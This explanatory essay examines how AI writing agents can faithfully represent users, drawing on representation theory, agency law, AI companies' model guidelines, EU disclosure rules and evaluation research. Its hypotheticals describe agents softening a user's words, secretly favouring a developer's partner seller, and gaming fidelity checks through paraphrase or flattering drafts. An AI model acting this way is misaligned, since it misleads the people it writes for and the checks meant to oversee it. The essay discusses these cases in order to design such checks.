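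In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that representatives must act in the voters' interest and also respond to their wishes. Someone who constantly did the opposite of what the voters wanted wouldn't be representing them, however wise the decisions were, while someone who only carried out orders would be more like a tool than a representative. In her view, representatives may sometimes go against the voters' wishes, but then they owe the voters a good explanation of why doing so serves the voters' interests.

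Pitkin also thought that the right amount of independence depends on the question. An expert can settle a technical matter alone, but nobody can settle a matter of taste for someone else without asking. For Ruth's agent, the due date on an invoice is a technical matter, and whether to use the word "cheapskate" is a matter of taste. Whether the client is worth keeping is somewhere in between, though it is mostly up to Ruth.

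The comparison makes the trustee approach look better than it should. A member of parliament represents thousands of people who disagree with one another and can't consult them before every vote, whereas Ruth's agent represents only her and can reach her by phone.

### The angry message

The worst thing the agent could do is soften the message. An email saying that Ruth is "disappointed by the delay" is neither what she typed nor what she meant. It may not even serve her interests, because a publisher that ignores invoices may need to hear that she is furious. Current models may well soften it anyway, as one did with a student's objection to self-driving cars. Holding the email until morning without telling her would be kinder, but it would leave her believing she had sent it.

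So the agent should ask her once, with a question that reminds her of something she may have lost sight of and offers an easy alternative: "You told me you wanted to keep this client. Shall I send this now, or at nine tomorrow?" This is better than "Are you sure?", because she is already sure. If she says now, the agent should send it as she wrote it.

An agent that asked Ruth about every blunt message would be exhausting. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she will regret the message, multiplied by the harm it would do her, outweighs the inconvenience of the interruption. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she will regret it, and losing the client would cost her $10,000, the expected loss is $2,000, which easily justifies a ten-second question. A rude reply to a parking company probably doesn't justify one. The agent should judge harm as Ruth would. If she has thought it over and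 no longer wants clients who pay late, the agent shouldn't count losing this one as harm.

Ruth could also settle the matter in advance by telling the agent to hold anything angry until morning. The agent would then weigh one of her instructions against another, which is easier to defend than acting on its own opinion of her temper.

### A claim the agent knows is false

Owen's booking system failed on Saturday, and a hotel couldn't check its guests in. He asks his agent to tell the hotel that its internet provider caused the failure. The agent can read the server logs, which show that an update from Owen's team caused the failure.

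Owen may not have seen the logs. In that case, what he typed is false, but he intends to tell the hotel the real cause, and sending an explanation that the hotel can disprove would hurt him. The agent should show him the logs before it writes anything. It shouldn't correct the claim and send the email without asking him, because "our update caused the failure" is an admission that could cost the company money, and Owen hasn't made it. The agent could also be mistaken, perhaps because the provider had failed an hour earlier, which the server logs wouldn't show.

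If Owen has seen the logs and wants to blame the provider anyway, the agent has nothing to clarify with him. His words and his intention agree, and the lie may even serve his interests if the hotel never finds out. The agent should still refuse to write it because of what it owes the hotel. It should tell Owen that it is refusing, rather than hand him something vague and let him think it has done what he asked.

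### An instruction that didn't foresee the situation

Before a two-week holiday, Ruth tells her agent, "If anyone offers me work in August, say I'm away and can't do it." On 12 August, the art director writes that an author Ruth has long admired wants her to do a cover. The work would start in October, but he needs an answer by Friday.

Taken literally, the instruction applies, because he made the offer in August. But Ruth was almost certainly thinking of work she would do in August. Accepting seems to be in her interests, but the agent doesn't know what else she has planned for October, and she hasn't authorised it to take on work.

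The agent should message Ruth and tell the art director that she is away and that it has forwarded his offer to her. If she hasn't answered by Friday, it should ask him for more time. He may say no, and Ruth would then lose the job because the agent was kept within its mandate. She could avoid this next time by giving the agent more freedom.

An agent should ask the principal when the principal may not know something the agent knows, or when two readings of an instruction would lead to messages that are hard to take back. It shouldn't ask merely because it would have made a different choice.

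### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Some of its wording may have changed since, because a revision on 29 October 2026 gave clearer guidance on human intent and oversight, among other subjects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Both documents state aims, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet them.

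Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for a word that means happy may be too literal, because they may want several. If someone asks for help with the flow of an essay, changing its content would be too liberal, because they probably don't want that. An agent that changes "can't support" to "some concerns" while tidying Owen's grammar is also interpreting the request too liberally.

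Claude should also consider the user's deeper goals, unstated standards and long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. It should ask about "genuine ambiguity", although Askell and colleagues also list unnecessary questions about simple tasks among the habits that would make Claude annoying. If it won't do part of a task, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker version as its best.

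In an example from Anthropic, a business tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and then a customer writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers don't speak English, or it may have wanted replies in English whatever language the customer used. If the context doesn't settle this, Claude might reply formally in both languages. The holding message to the art director is likewise acceptable whichever kind of August work Ruth meant.

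OpenAI's document asks models to respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the application's developer, then the user's. When two instructions from the same source conflict, the later one normally overrides the earlier one, so Ruth's late-night order overrides her earlier note. But an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects it is mistaken. OpenAI also wants models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and gives sending an email as one example.

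OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe another principle, added in September 2025, which compares the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The assistant may only take actions, pursue subgoals and incur costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. Accepting the October job for Ruth would violate this principle.

Neither company wants a model that simply does whatever it thinks best. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

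### Loyalty, authority and candour

American courts have long decided what one person owes another when acting for them. The American Law Institute summarises the rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not law but is often followed by judges. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares those rules with how developers train AI agents.

A human agent's implied authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day and will pay up to $100. The agent could reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. But an agent who spends $150 without authority has to pay the extra $50. The law therefore lets agents fill gaps in their instructions, but not exceed a limit the principal has set.

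The duty of loyalty requires agents to put the principal's interests ahead of their own. If a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't keep the difference. But the Restatement also requires agents to obey lawful instructions, even unwise ones, so the duty of loyalty doesn't entitle an agent to do whatever seems best for the principal.

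Under the duty of candour in section 8.11, agents must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that they have reason to know the principal would want, or that matter to the agent's duties. Owen's agent does this when it shows him the logs. The word "lawful" matters in the other version of his case, because a human agent who knowingly deceived the hotel could be liable for the harm even if Owen had ordered it.

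Together, these duties suggest that the agent should handle Ruth's angry email the same way, by reminding her of what she may have forgotten and then doing as she says. But human agents obey these duties partly because they could lose money or go to prison if they don't, and Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalties.

### Should AI agents be fiduciaries?

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally for another person, as lawyers must for their clients. Human agents are fiduciaries too. Riedl and Desai think developers should train AI agents to be loyal in this sense, because being helpful isn't enough.

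In their example, a user asks an agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the more expensive offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A developer could instruct the agent to do this without the user seeing the instruction, and OpenAI ranks the developer above the user. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit this. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests.

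A developer can cause the same harm with good intentions. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent pays more than it needs to for a phonograph because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which the agent was trained to care about. The buyer had no say in this. Similarly, an agent that softens Ruth's complaint because its developer prefers polite text disadvantages her to suit the developer's taste.

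Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a chatbot should have an adviser's duties if a company designs it to seem like an attentive adviser and people tell it about their health and money. It should disclose conflicts of interest, protect what users tell it, and not prolong conversations at the expense of their wellbeing.

One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agents. This is sensible for advice, but it gets complicated when agents negotiate, because Ruth and the art director may both use agents from the same company. A human agent needs consent from both sides to act for both in one deal, and it isn't obvious how a company with millions of users would get it.

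Another objection is that the duty isn't feasible. Erickson answers that law firms and doctors manage it. But they usually meet the people they serve and can ask about their circumstances, while Ruth's agent may know her only from a few files and a lot of email. An agent that knows so little about someone can't be confident about their best interests.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. An agent with a duty to act in Ruth's best interests might refuse to send her angry email, or to accept a badly paid job that she wants for sentimental reasons. Erickson discusses someone who asks for tips on vaping. The agent could warn them of the risks and still answer, and refuse only when an act is illegal or highly unethical. When to refuse would depend on how likely and severe the harm is and whether it affects other people. This leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever designs the agent.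 A writing agent can also be paternalistic without refusing anything, by changing what Ruth says.

But a fiduciary doesn't have to be paternalistic. American lawyers are fiduciaries, and their professional rules leave the decision to settle a case to the client. A duty of loyalty and candour would prohibit the secret deal with the seller and require the agent to warn Ruth about her email, without allowing it to overrule her. That seems the right duty for an agent that writes in her name. A general duty to pursue her best interests goes too far, because she has to live with what the agent writes.

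### What the other side is owed

The agent must be honest with the art director, though it doesn't have to help him. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests". So Ruth's agent can decline to discuss her October schedule, but it can't say that October is full when it isn't. It also shouldn't mention her busy spring to make him assume that her autumn is busy too. Askell and colleagues include "technically true statements" and "misleading implicature" among the ways of creating a false impression.

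These honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts as itself. Whether Claude should help a user mislead someone else depends on the harm it would do. Owen's email about Tuesday let Helen think he had only just heard from the testers. If he asks for that email and sends it himself, whether Claude should write it depends on the harm to Helen and anyone else affected.

This seems right for small matters. People keep embarrassing facts from their colleagues every day, and few would want an assistant that stopped them. The agent should still tell Owen what Helen will conclude, because he may not have noticed. But if the agent is answering Helen's questions by itself, and Owen hasn't asked it to hide anything, it has no authority to mislead her on his behalf.

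The art director might also ask whether he is really talking to Ruth. Anthropic tells Claude never to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. The art director isn't a user, but Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive "anyone it's interacting with". On that principle, an agent answering his emails shouldn't tell him it is Ruth.

### Who is "I"?

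An email that says "I" and ends with Ruth's name suggests that she is speaking, even if nobody asks. In *My AI executive assistant writes in its own voice*, Rajiv describes one way to avoid this. He uses one agent to draft messages in his voice, reviewing every word, and another to handle routine matters such as scheduling. His rules told both to write as "I", meaning him, and to disclose the agent in a signature. The scheduling agent broke the first rule when it told a team, "Rajiv is on staycation Monday and Tuesday." He preferred this and changed the rule.

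Rajiv has the assistant write about him in the third person partly because signatures get lost when people forward or quote an email, while a sentence about "Rajiv" still reads as someone else's. Also, if the assistant gets a detail wrong, he can correct it without having said anything false himself. He therefore feels able to delegate more, though the assistant never gives his opinions, makes commitments or criticises anyone. He also doesn't let it thank people for him, because "Rajiv appreciates the quick turnaround" suggests that he couldn't be bothered to say so himself.

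Rajiv describes his own practice and doesn't report what recipients think of it. But an agent that writes "Ruth is away until the 24th" at least meets Ludwig's condition that the audience should know it is hearing a spokesperson. Writing in the third person doesn't protect Ruth from bad commitments, since an agreement may bind her whichever pronoun the agent used.

Riedl and Desai also want AI agents to disclose whom they represent. The agency rules they draw on mostly deal with a hidden principal, where a seller thinks the agent is the buyer and can't judge whether the real buyer will pay. The art director has the reverse problem, because he knows who will draw his cover but not who is writing to him.

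A reasonable rule is that the agent may write "I" as Ruth if she reads and approves the message before it is sent, and should otherwise write as her assistant. Her review is an imperfect safeguard, but it makes the statement hers. Trivial messages can be an exception, since an unreviewed "Got it" is unlikely to mislead anyone about anything important.

### The case for not mentioning the AI

Long practice suggests that Ruth doesn't need to disclose the AI's part in the email if she has read it, though some people would say she should. Politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote, and executives sign letters that their secretaries drafted. Few people think this is dishonest, because signing a text means standing behind it, whoever wrote it.

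Recipients may not learn much from a disclosure, either. "Written with AI" could refer to a corrected comma or to a whole letter generated from four words. Disclosing AI use can also hurt authors. Nakano and colleagues found that it generally made them seem less trustworthy and caring. The harm could be greatest for the people who need the most help, such as those with dyslexia or those writing in a second language, and they may not want to explain why they use AI.

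The same finding can support the opposite view. If learning about the AI changes what recipients think of a message, perhaps they had a right to know. But people may also think less of a letter when they learn that its writer has dyslexia, and nobody is obliged to tell them that.

A more useful test is whether the recipient is relying on the person having found the words. The art director isn't, because he wants to know whether the price will change. An employer assessing a writing sample does rely on it, and so does an editor who has asked for a reviewer's own judgement. In those cases, the writer should disclose the help or do without it. A grieving friend may also care that someone thought about what to say. Disclosing an agent's help would spoil a letter of condolence, which is a good reason for Ruth to write it herself. If she does use an agent, she shouldn't lie about it if anyone asks.

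### What Article 50 requires

European law mostly doesn't require people to disclose that AI wrote a private letter. Under Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed giving some AI providers more time to meet a separate duty to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, but it didn't propose delaying the disclosure duty for published text.

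Ruth doesn't publish her emails to the art director, so this duty doesn't cover them. It would probably cover Owen's company if an agent wrote and posted notices on its website about a leak of hotel guests' data.

The company wouldn't have to label the notices if they had gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation held editorial responsibility for publishing them. This exemption resembles the argument for undisclosed ghostwriting, since it lets someone who checks a text and takes responsibility for it publish it without mentioning the AI. Article 50 doesn't say how careful the review must be, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study mostly left the AI paragraphs as they were.

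Article 50 also requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That could well apply to an agent that answers the art director's emails unsupervised. If so, it would be hard to defend in the EU for the agent to write as "I" without disclosing that it is an AI.

The owner of MJ Rathbun said they hadn't read the agent's post before it appeared, so they couldn't have relied on the exception for human review. But the duty didn't yet apply in February 2026, and the Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use an AI system for personal, non-professional activities.

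## How can fidelity be specified and checked?

The simplest test of whether an agent represents Ruth is whether it writes exactly what she would have written. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test is both too strict and too weak, and proposes judging a representative by the outcomes it brings about.

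The test is too strict because much of what people write has no effect on what happens next. If the agent opens with "Hello" where Ruth would have written "Hi", the art director still pays $1,200. Jarrett and colleagues imagine dividing every utterance into a relevant and an irrelevant part, as one might separate meaning from form, and matching only the relevant part. But they admit that the division is seldom obvious.

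The test is too weak because small mismatches add up over a conversation. Suppose each of the agent's replies has a 95 per cent chance of matching Ruth's. The chance that ten in a row all match is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and after the first mismatch the art director is responding to something Ruth wouldn't have said.

### Judging a representative by outcomes

Jarrett and colleagues use "mechanism" for any procedure that turns what people say into a decision, such as a mediator's method or the way an art director settles what to pay. They define three ways in which an agent can be equivalent to the person it represents:

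1. Same replies: in every situation, the agent gives each possible reply with the same probability as the person would.
2. Same next step: the procedure responds to the latest message and the agent replies. Any quantity that depends on the new situation and the reply then has the same average value as if the person had replied.
3. Same outcomes: at the end of the conversation, the average payoff is the same as if the person had done the talking.

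The last two requirements must hold for every procedure and every quantity or payoff under consideration. Jarrett and colleagues prove that an agent that gives the same replies as the person also produces the same next step and, under a technical condition, the same outcomes. They think the least demanding requirement, having the same outcomes, is the best definition of representation.

Few agents will meet it exactly, so they measure how far an agent falls short. With the simplest measure of difference, the formula is

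representativity = max | E(payoff when the person speaks) − E(payoff when the agent speaks) |

where E is the expected value and the maximum is over all the procedures and payoffs considered. Despite the name, a lower figure is better and zero is perfect.

Suppose Ruth would always refuse the discount and would end 60 per cent of her refusals with a joke. Agent A always refuses but never jokes. Agent B jokes as often as Ruth does, but writes that she can't offer a discount "at this time". The art director pays what Ruth has billed unless the refusal sounds temporary, in which case he asks again in March. If he asks again, Ruth has a 50 per cent chance of giving in and taking $1,100.

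| How the art director decides | Ruth | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays what she has billed | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Asks again if a refusal sounds temporary | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,150 |
| Largest gap from Ruth | | $0 | $50 |

Agent A has a perfect score even though its replies differ from Ruth's. Agent B's score is $50, the larger of its two gaps. Averaging the gaps would give $25, and the average would shrink with every added procedure in which the wording made no difference. Taking the maximum prevents this, but it can only reveal problems under the procedures that somebody included.

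Agent A's perfect score shows why an agent can match a person's outcomes without preserving their voice. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the outcome test can be looser than the other two by constructing an agent that copies the relevant part of everything a person says but always adds the same irrelevant part, which is close to a definition of the generic voice.

An outcome test would take voice into account if outcomes depended on it, for instance if the art director hired the illustrators whose emails he enjoyed. The test could also treat the email itself as part of the outcome and rate the outcome as better for Ruth when the email sounds like her. Somebody would then have to measure how much an email sounds like Ruth, a difficulty the outcome test seemed to avoid.

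Equal outcomes don't guarantee honesty either. An agent that invented a rival offer of $1,500 might secure the same $1,200.

### A trial with written debates

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on debates from an earlier project. In that project, people in the UK were put in groups of three to five, and each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. An AI mediator drafted a statement for the group to agree on, each person critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it.

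The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on the critiques from 1,332 debates. The models then wrote critiques on behalf of different participants in 330 other debates, based on each person's opinion on the question and what that person had written about other questions. This personal material helped much more than demographic details.

The mediator then revised its statement using the models' critiques in place of one person's or the whole group's. Another model estimated how much the people whose critiques had been replaced would agree with the revised statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when the critiques came from the fine-tuned models, but fell significantly when they came from versions without fine-tuning.

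When the researchers replaced only one critique, the final statement was much the same whichever model wrote the critique. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A poor representative can therefore pass an outcome test because nothing it writes has much effect. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger model included this warning, while the smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well".

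This is an early demonstration. The models wrote only the critiques, and no participant said whether they felt well represented. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents to simulate decisions, not to replace the people who make them.

### Writing the requirement down

An outcome test compares two conversations, one with the agent and one without it. Owen can't run both before he emails Helen about the June date, but he can write down what the email must do. The mandates in Liu's negotiation test were explicit enough that software could check the logs for breaches without using another model as a judge.

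A specification for Owen's email might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims that must survive | (1) Owen doesn't support the June date. (2) The testers have asked him for three more weeks. (3) They have asked twice. (4) He should have told Helen sooner. |
| Strength of stance | Claim 1 is a refusal, not a concern or a request. Claim 4 is an admission, with no excuse attached. |
| Permitted commitments | He can talk on Thursday. No new release date and no promise to find one. |
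| Facts to withhold | One of the testers is looking for another job. |
| Voice samples | Twenty emails that Owen typed himself, mostly to Helen, including some refusals to other people. Nothing that an agent drafted. |
| Permitted changes | Add a greeting and missing words, correct spelling, and reorder claims 2 to 4. Claim 1 stays in the first sentence. |
| Ask Owen first if | The email needs a fact or date he hasn't given, his note has two plausible readings, or something on file contradicts it. |

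Filling in seven fields is too much work for a three-line email. The last three would be nearly the same for most of Owen's messages to colleagues, so he could set them once. The agent could fill in the other four from his note and show him only the claims and their strength, which take a few seconds to read.

Owen needs to read the specification himself. If an agent misread his "can't support" as a concern, it would write "Owen has concerns" in the specification, and a draft that said the same would pass every comparison with it. Keeping his original note beside the specification lets a later reviewer discover the error.

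### Comparing claims in both directions

The checker should first look for each required claim in the draft, which reveals omissions. It should then check whether the specification supports each claim in the draft, which reveals additions, including promises and facts that Owen wanted to withhold.

Language models are much better at finding additions than omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models as judges of medical notes that AI had drafted from consultations. They paired each flawed note with a clean one and counted how often a judge scored the flawed one lower. Across eight judge designs, this happened 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission (guessing would give 50).

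A missing fact leaves no text for the judge to examine. Rewording the question or having several judges vote didn't solve this problem, but having the judge list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one separately helped. One version of this method detected 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2 per cent of the clean ones. Another detected 24.6 per cent, with 2.7 per cent false alarms.

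Most omissions still went undetected. Owen's email should be easier to check, because it has four required claims instead of several dozen and the specification already lists them. But *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can identify what someone has removed from a document, found that the task gets harder when less is missing, so an email that has lost only the word "twice" may be a hard case. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a human reader may be particularly useful for catching omissions.

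The methods that Fox and colleagues tested also failed when a note restated the missing fact elsewhere. For example, an agent might leave the refusal out of an email's opening but later write "whatever date we end up with". A checker could accept that phrase as a restatement of the refusal, though Helen might not consider it enough.

Smooth rewriting also makes altered claims harder to detect. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one expression in each of 80 passages, for example from "some" to "all" or from "roughly" to "exactly". He asked four models whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original. He then had a model reword everything except the sentence with the change, and asked again. Finally, he showed the judges the same rewrites with a short checklist covering qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and similar features. Every altered passage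 should have failed, but the judges approved many of them:

| Judge | Only the expression changed | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

In one case, DeepSeek flagged a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. With the checklist, it rejected the same text. The judge had therefore detected the change without the checklist, but didn't treat it as a change of meaning until the prompt told it to.

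These results don't isolate the effect of fluent prose, because the rewriting may have introduced other changes. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the rewrites and found a possible further shift in 20. Any further shift gave the judges more reason to reject the rewrite. The checklist may also make judges too strict. With it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the original only in having a heading. The experiment didn't test the checklist on good paraphrases.

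A plain text search can supplement the judge in checking whether the agent disclosed facts it should have withheld. Liu's software searched everything the agent sent for distinctive strings, such as an account balance or a diagnosis. It counted a principal's price limit as disclosed only if the figure appeared in a sentence with wording about limits or authority, so that the agent could still propose that price. Such a search takes little compute and is consistent, but it misses paraphrases. For example, a search for "October" wouldn't find "I've a quiet autumn coming up" in an email from Ruth's agent.

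An agent's email can pass the comparison in both directions and still mislead Helen through emphasis or implication. For example, the agent could put all four claims in a final paragraph, after two paragraphs of thanks, without omitting or adding any claim. The specification therefore fixes where the refusal appears, and someone who knows roughly what Helen knows should still read the email and say what they would conclude from it.

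### Rating the stance blind

A rewrite can keep a claim but change how strongly it is stated, so strength needs its own check. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether rewriting changes how certain a text sounds. Their method would also work for checking whether an agent preserves the strength of Owen's refusal.

They showed a model the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without saying which was which, and asked which expressed the main finding with greater certainty. The five possible answers ran from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They then asked again with the order reversed, because judges can favour a text for its position. They recorded a tie if the two answers pointed in opposite directions, and used the smaller difference if the answers agreed on direction but not size.

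People find these judgements difficult too. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people rate 240 pairs of texts, agreement was weak, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average person's. A model judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one human rater, but one human rater isn't very reliable, so it would be better to ask several people about a message that matters.

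The check is needed because a model told to preserve certainty may still change it. With simple prompts, five models changed the certainty of scientific findings in 50.6 per cent of paraphrases and 64.3 per cent of rewrites as news. With added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty, they still did so in 40.1 and 41.9 per cent. The instructions mostly corrected the models' tendency to overstate. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so averaging the changes would have shown almost no distortion.

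Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem either. Peters and Chin-Yee had suggested it for summaries, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion at a temperature of zero, mainly because the models overstated more.

A certainty rating is little help in telling a request from a refusal. "Could we please move the June date?" is a request, but it doesn't sound uncertain. Raters of Owen's email should therefore also say whether the writer is refusing, asking or raising a concern. They need to see the whole email, because an agent could write "I can't support the June date" and take it back two sentences later with "Let's see how May goes."

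### Measuring style against Owen's own range

Owen's emails vary in style, so a draft shouldn't have to match their average. A fairer test is whether the draft differs from his emails more than they differ from one another. Gupta and Ishihara set their threshold for a successful imitation this way, but they calculated it from long product reviews, and Owen would need one based on his own emails.

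*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) shows how much such reference points matter. Sawant had a model write blog posts in the style of 50 bloggers, using four methods, and compared them with the bloggers' own posts in LUAR, the style embedding that Baumler and colleagues also used. The imitations' average similarity to the target's writing was between 0.48 and 0.51, depending on the method. Two sets of posts by the same blogger had a similarity of 0.756, and sets by different bloggers had 0.626, so by this measure the imitations resembled their targets less than other bloggers' posts did.

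Model judges gave a more flattering and less believable result. Sawant had a model judge list five traits of each blogger's style and then look for them in new texts. It found 54 per cent of the traits in posts that a model had written from a style profile, but only 43 per cent in the blogger's own posts. He attributes this to circularity, since one model had described the style in general terms and another was looking for the same sort of features. When the judge listed the traits a second time, most of them were different.

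The judge did no better when Sawant asked whether the same person could have written two texts. The answer was yes for 30 per cent of the real bloggers' posts and 36 per cent of the imitations produced by the most successful method. A judge that accepts imitations more often than originals shouldn't be used to decide whether an email sounds like Owen. But Sawant used only one, fairly small judge, and a stronger one might do better.

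*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger judges on a simpler task. Given a sample of someone's writing, the judge had to pick which of two other texts was closer in style. The best judge, GPT-4.1, was right 80.7 per cent of the time when one text was by the same person and the other by someone else. Its accuracy fell to 67.8 per cent on the comparison an agent's developer needs most, where a model had written both texts but had seen a sample of the person's writing for only one of them. BLEU, an old measure that counts shared sequences of words, reached 63.1 per cent on that comparison, which wasn't significantly worse than GPT-4.1.

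Short texts were the hardest, and even the best combination of measures did little better than guessing on corporate emails and Reddit posts. Sawant's results also suggest that longer samples help. With single posts, which averaged about 200 words, a pair by the same blogger had a 76 per cent chance of scoring as more similar than a pair by different bloggers. With five posts at a time, the chance was 96 per cent. Owen's emails are much shorter than these samples, so a style score for one of them means very little. Comparing a month of the agent's emails with a month of his own would be more useful, and could show whether the agent is drifting towards its default style.

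This check does not measure meaning. An agent could imitate Owen's style perfectly while writing that June is fine. It could also get a good score by reusing his sentences, as Gemini did with the reviewers' sentences in Gupta and Ishihara's study.

### Searching for copied phrases

Gupta and Ishihara looked for near copies as well as exact ones. One of their measures divides each sentence into overlapping sequences of three words and calculates

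Jaccard similarity = sequences in both sentences / distinct sequences in either

"Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" contains seven three-word sequences. Gemini's version, which replaces "fitbit" with "the developers", contains eight. The two sentences share five of the ten distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.5. Gupta and Ishihara counted sentence pairs whose similarity was above 0.3 or whose characters matched by at least 85 per cent.

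They also ran the same search on two sets of reviews by each person. The equivalent check for an agent would be to measure how often Owen repeats himself before deciding that the agent repeats him too much. Without this baseline, "Thanks, Tuesday works" would count against the agent, even though Owen writes it every week.

The software can't tell a harmless habit from an old promise, so someone should compare every match with the permitted commitments, even if Owen uses the phrase often. An agent can easily evade the search by paraphrasing. If it turns Ruth's old line "pay me whenever suits" into "there's no hurry with payment", it has repeated her commitment in different words. An agent can also pass by copying nothing and writing in a generic style.

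### Letting Owen choose blind

Owen knows things that aren't in any file, so the last check is to show him two versions in random order, without saying who or what wrote them, and ask which he would send. If he has written a version himself, it should be one of the two.

The labels matter because people judge style differently when they know its source. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants judged passages modelled on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles. Changing whether a passage was labelled as written by a person or an AI shifted participants' choices by 13.7 percentage points. Owen might reject a good draft because he dislikes AI, or accept a bad one because he thinks he wrote it.

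A blind choice can show that Owen hates a phrase, or that he would never joke with Helen about a missed deadline. It is a poor way to find distortions he likes, so an agent could win his approval every time by making him sound slightly more competent than he is. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers liked the AI paragraphs less after reranking made them more faithful. In Baumler and colleagues' study, participants thought their edited drafts sounded like them even though the drafts were still closer to the model's style.

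Owen's choice between two versions is more informative if they differ in only one respect, because it is then clear which difference he was responding to. For example, one version might say "I can't support the June date" and the other "I can't support the June date as it stands".

### Two drafts and a misleading average

Suppose Owen's agent produces this draft:

> Helen, I can't support the June date as it stands. The testers have asked me for three more weeks, and I should have told you sooner. I'm free on Thursday if you want to talk. I'll take care of it.

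It sounds like Owen, who often ends emails with "Leave it with me". But it leaves out the word "twice", and "as it stands" suggests that he would support the plan with some change. "Leave it with me" also sounds like a promise to find a new date, which the specification rules out.

The table compares this draft with the earlier, stiff one, which began "I am not in a position to support the proposed June date" and mentioned "two occasions". The scores are invented, and the best possible score is 1.

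| Check | Draft in Owen's style | Stiff draft |
|---|---|---|
| Required claims that survive | 0.75 (3 of 4) | 1.00 (4 of 4) |
| Claims in the draft that the specification allows | 0.80 (4 of 5) | 1.00 (all) |
| Strength of stance | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Style within Owen's own range | 1.00 (yes) | 0.00 (no) |
| Sentences not copied from old emails | 0.75 (3 of 4) | 1.00 (all) |
| Owen's blind choice | 1.00 (chosen) | 0.00 (not chosen) |
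| Average | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For the stance score, five raters compared each draft's refusal with "I can't support the June date" on a scale from −2 (much weaker) to 2 (much stronger). Four gave the first draft −1 and one gave it 0, for an average of −0.8. The score is 1 minus half the absolute value of the average, so the first draft scores 0.60.

The first draft has the higher average, but Helen would wrongly conclude from it that June might still be possible, that the testers had asked only once, and that Owen was working on a new date. She would understand everything correctly from the stiff draft but wonder about Owen's tone. Even if the first three checks count double, the first draft still scores slightly higher, 0.783 to 0.778. Heavier weights on those checks would reverse the order here, but with any fixed weights, a high enough score for voice can make up for some loss of meaning.

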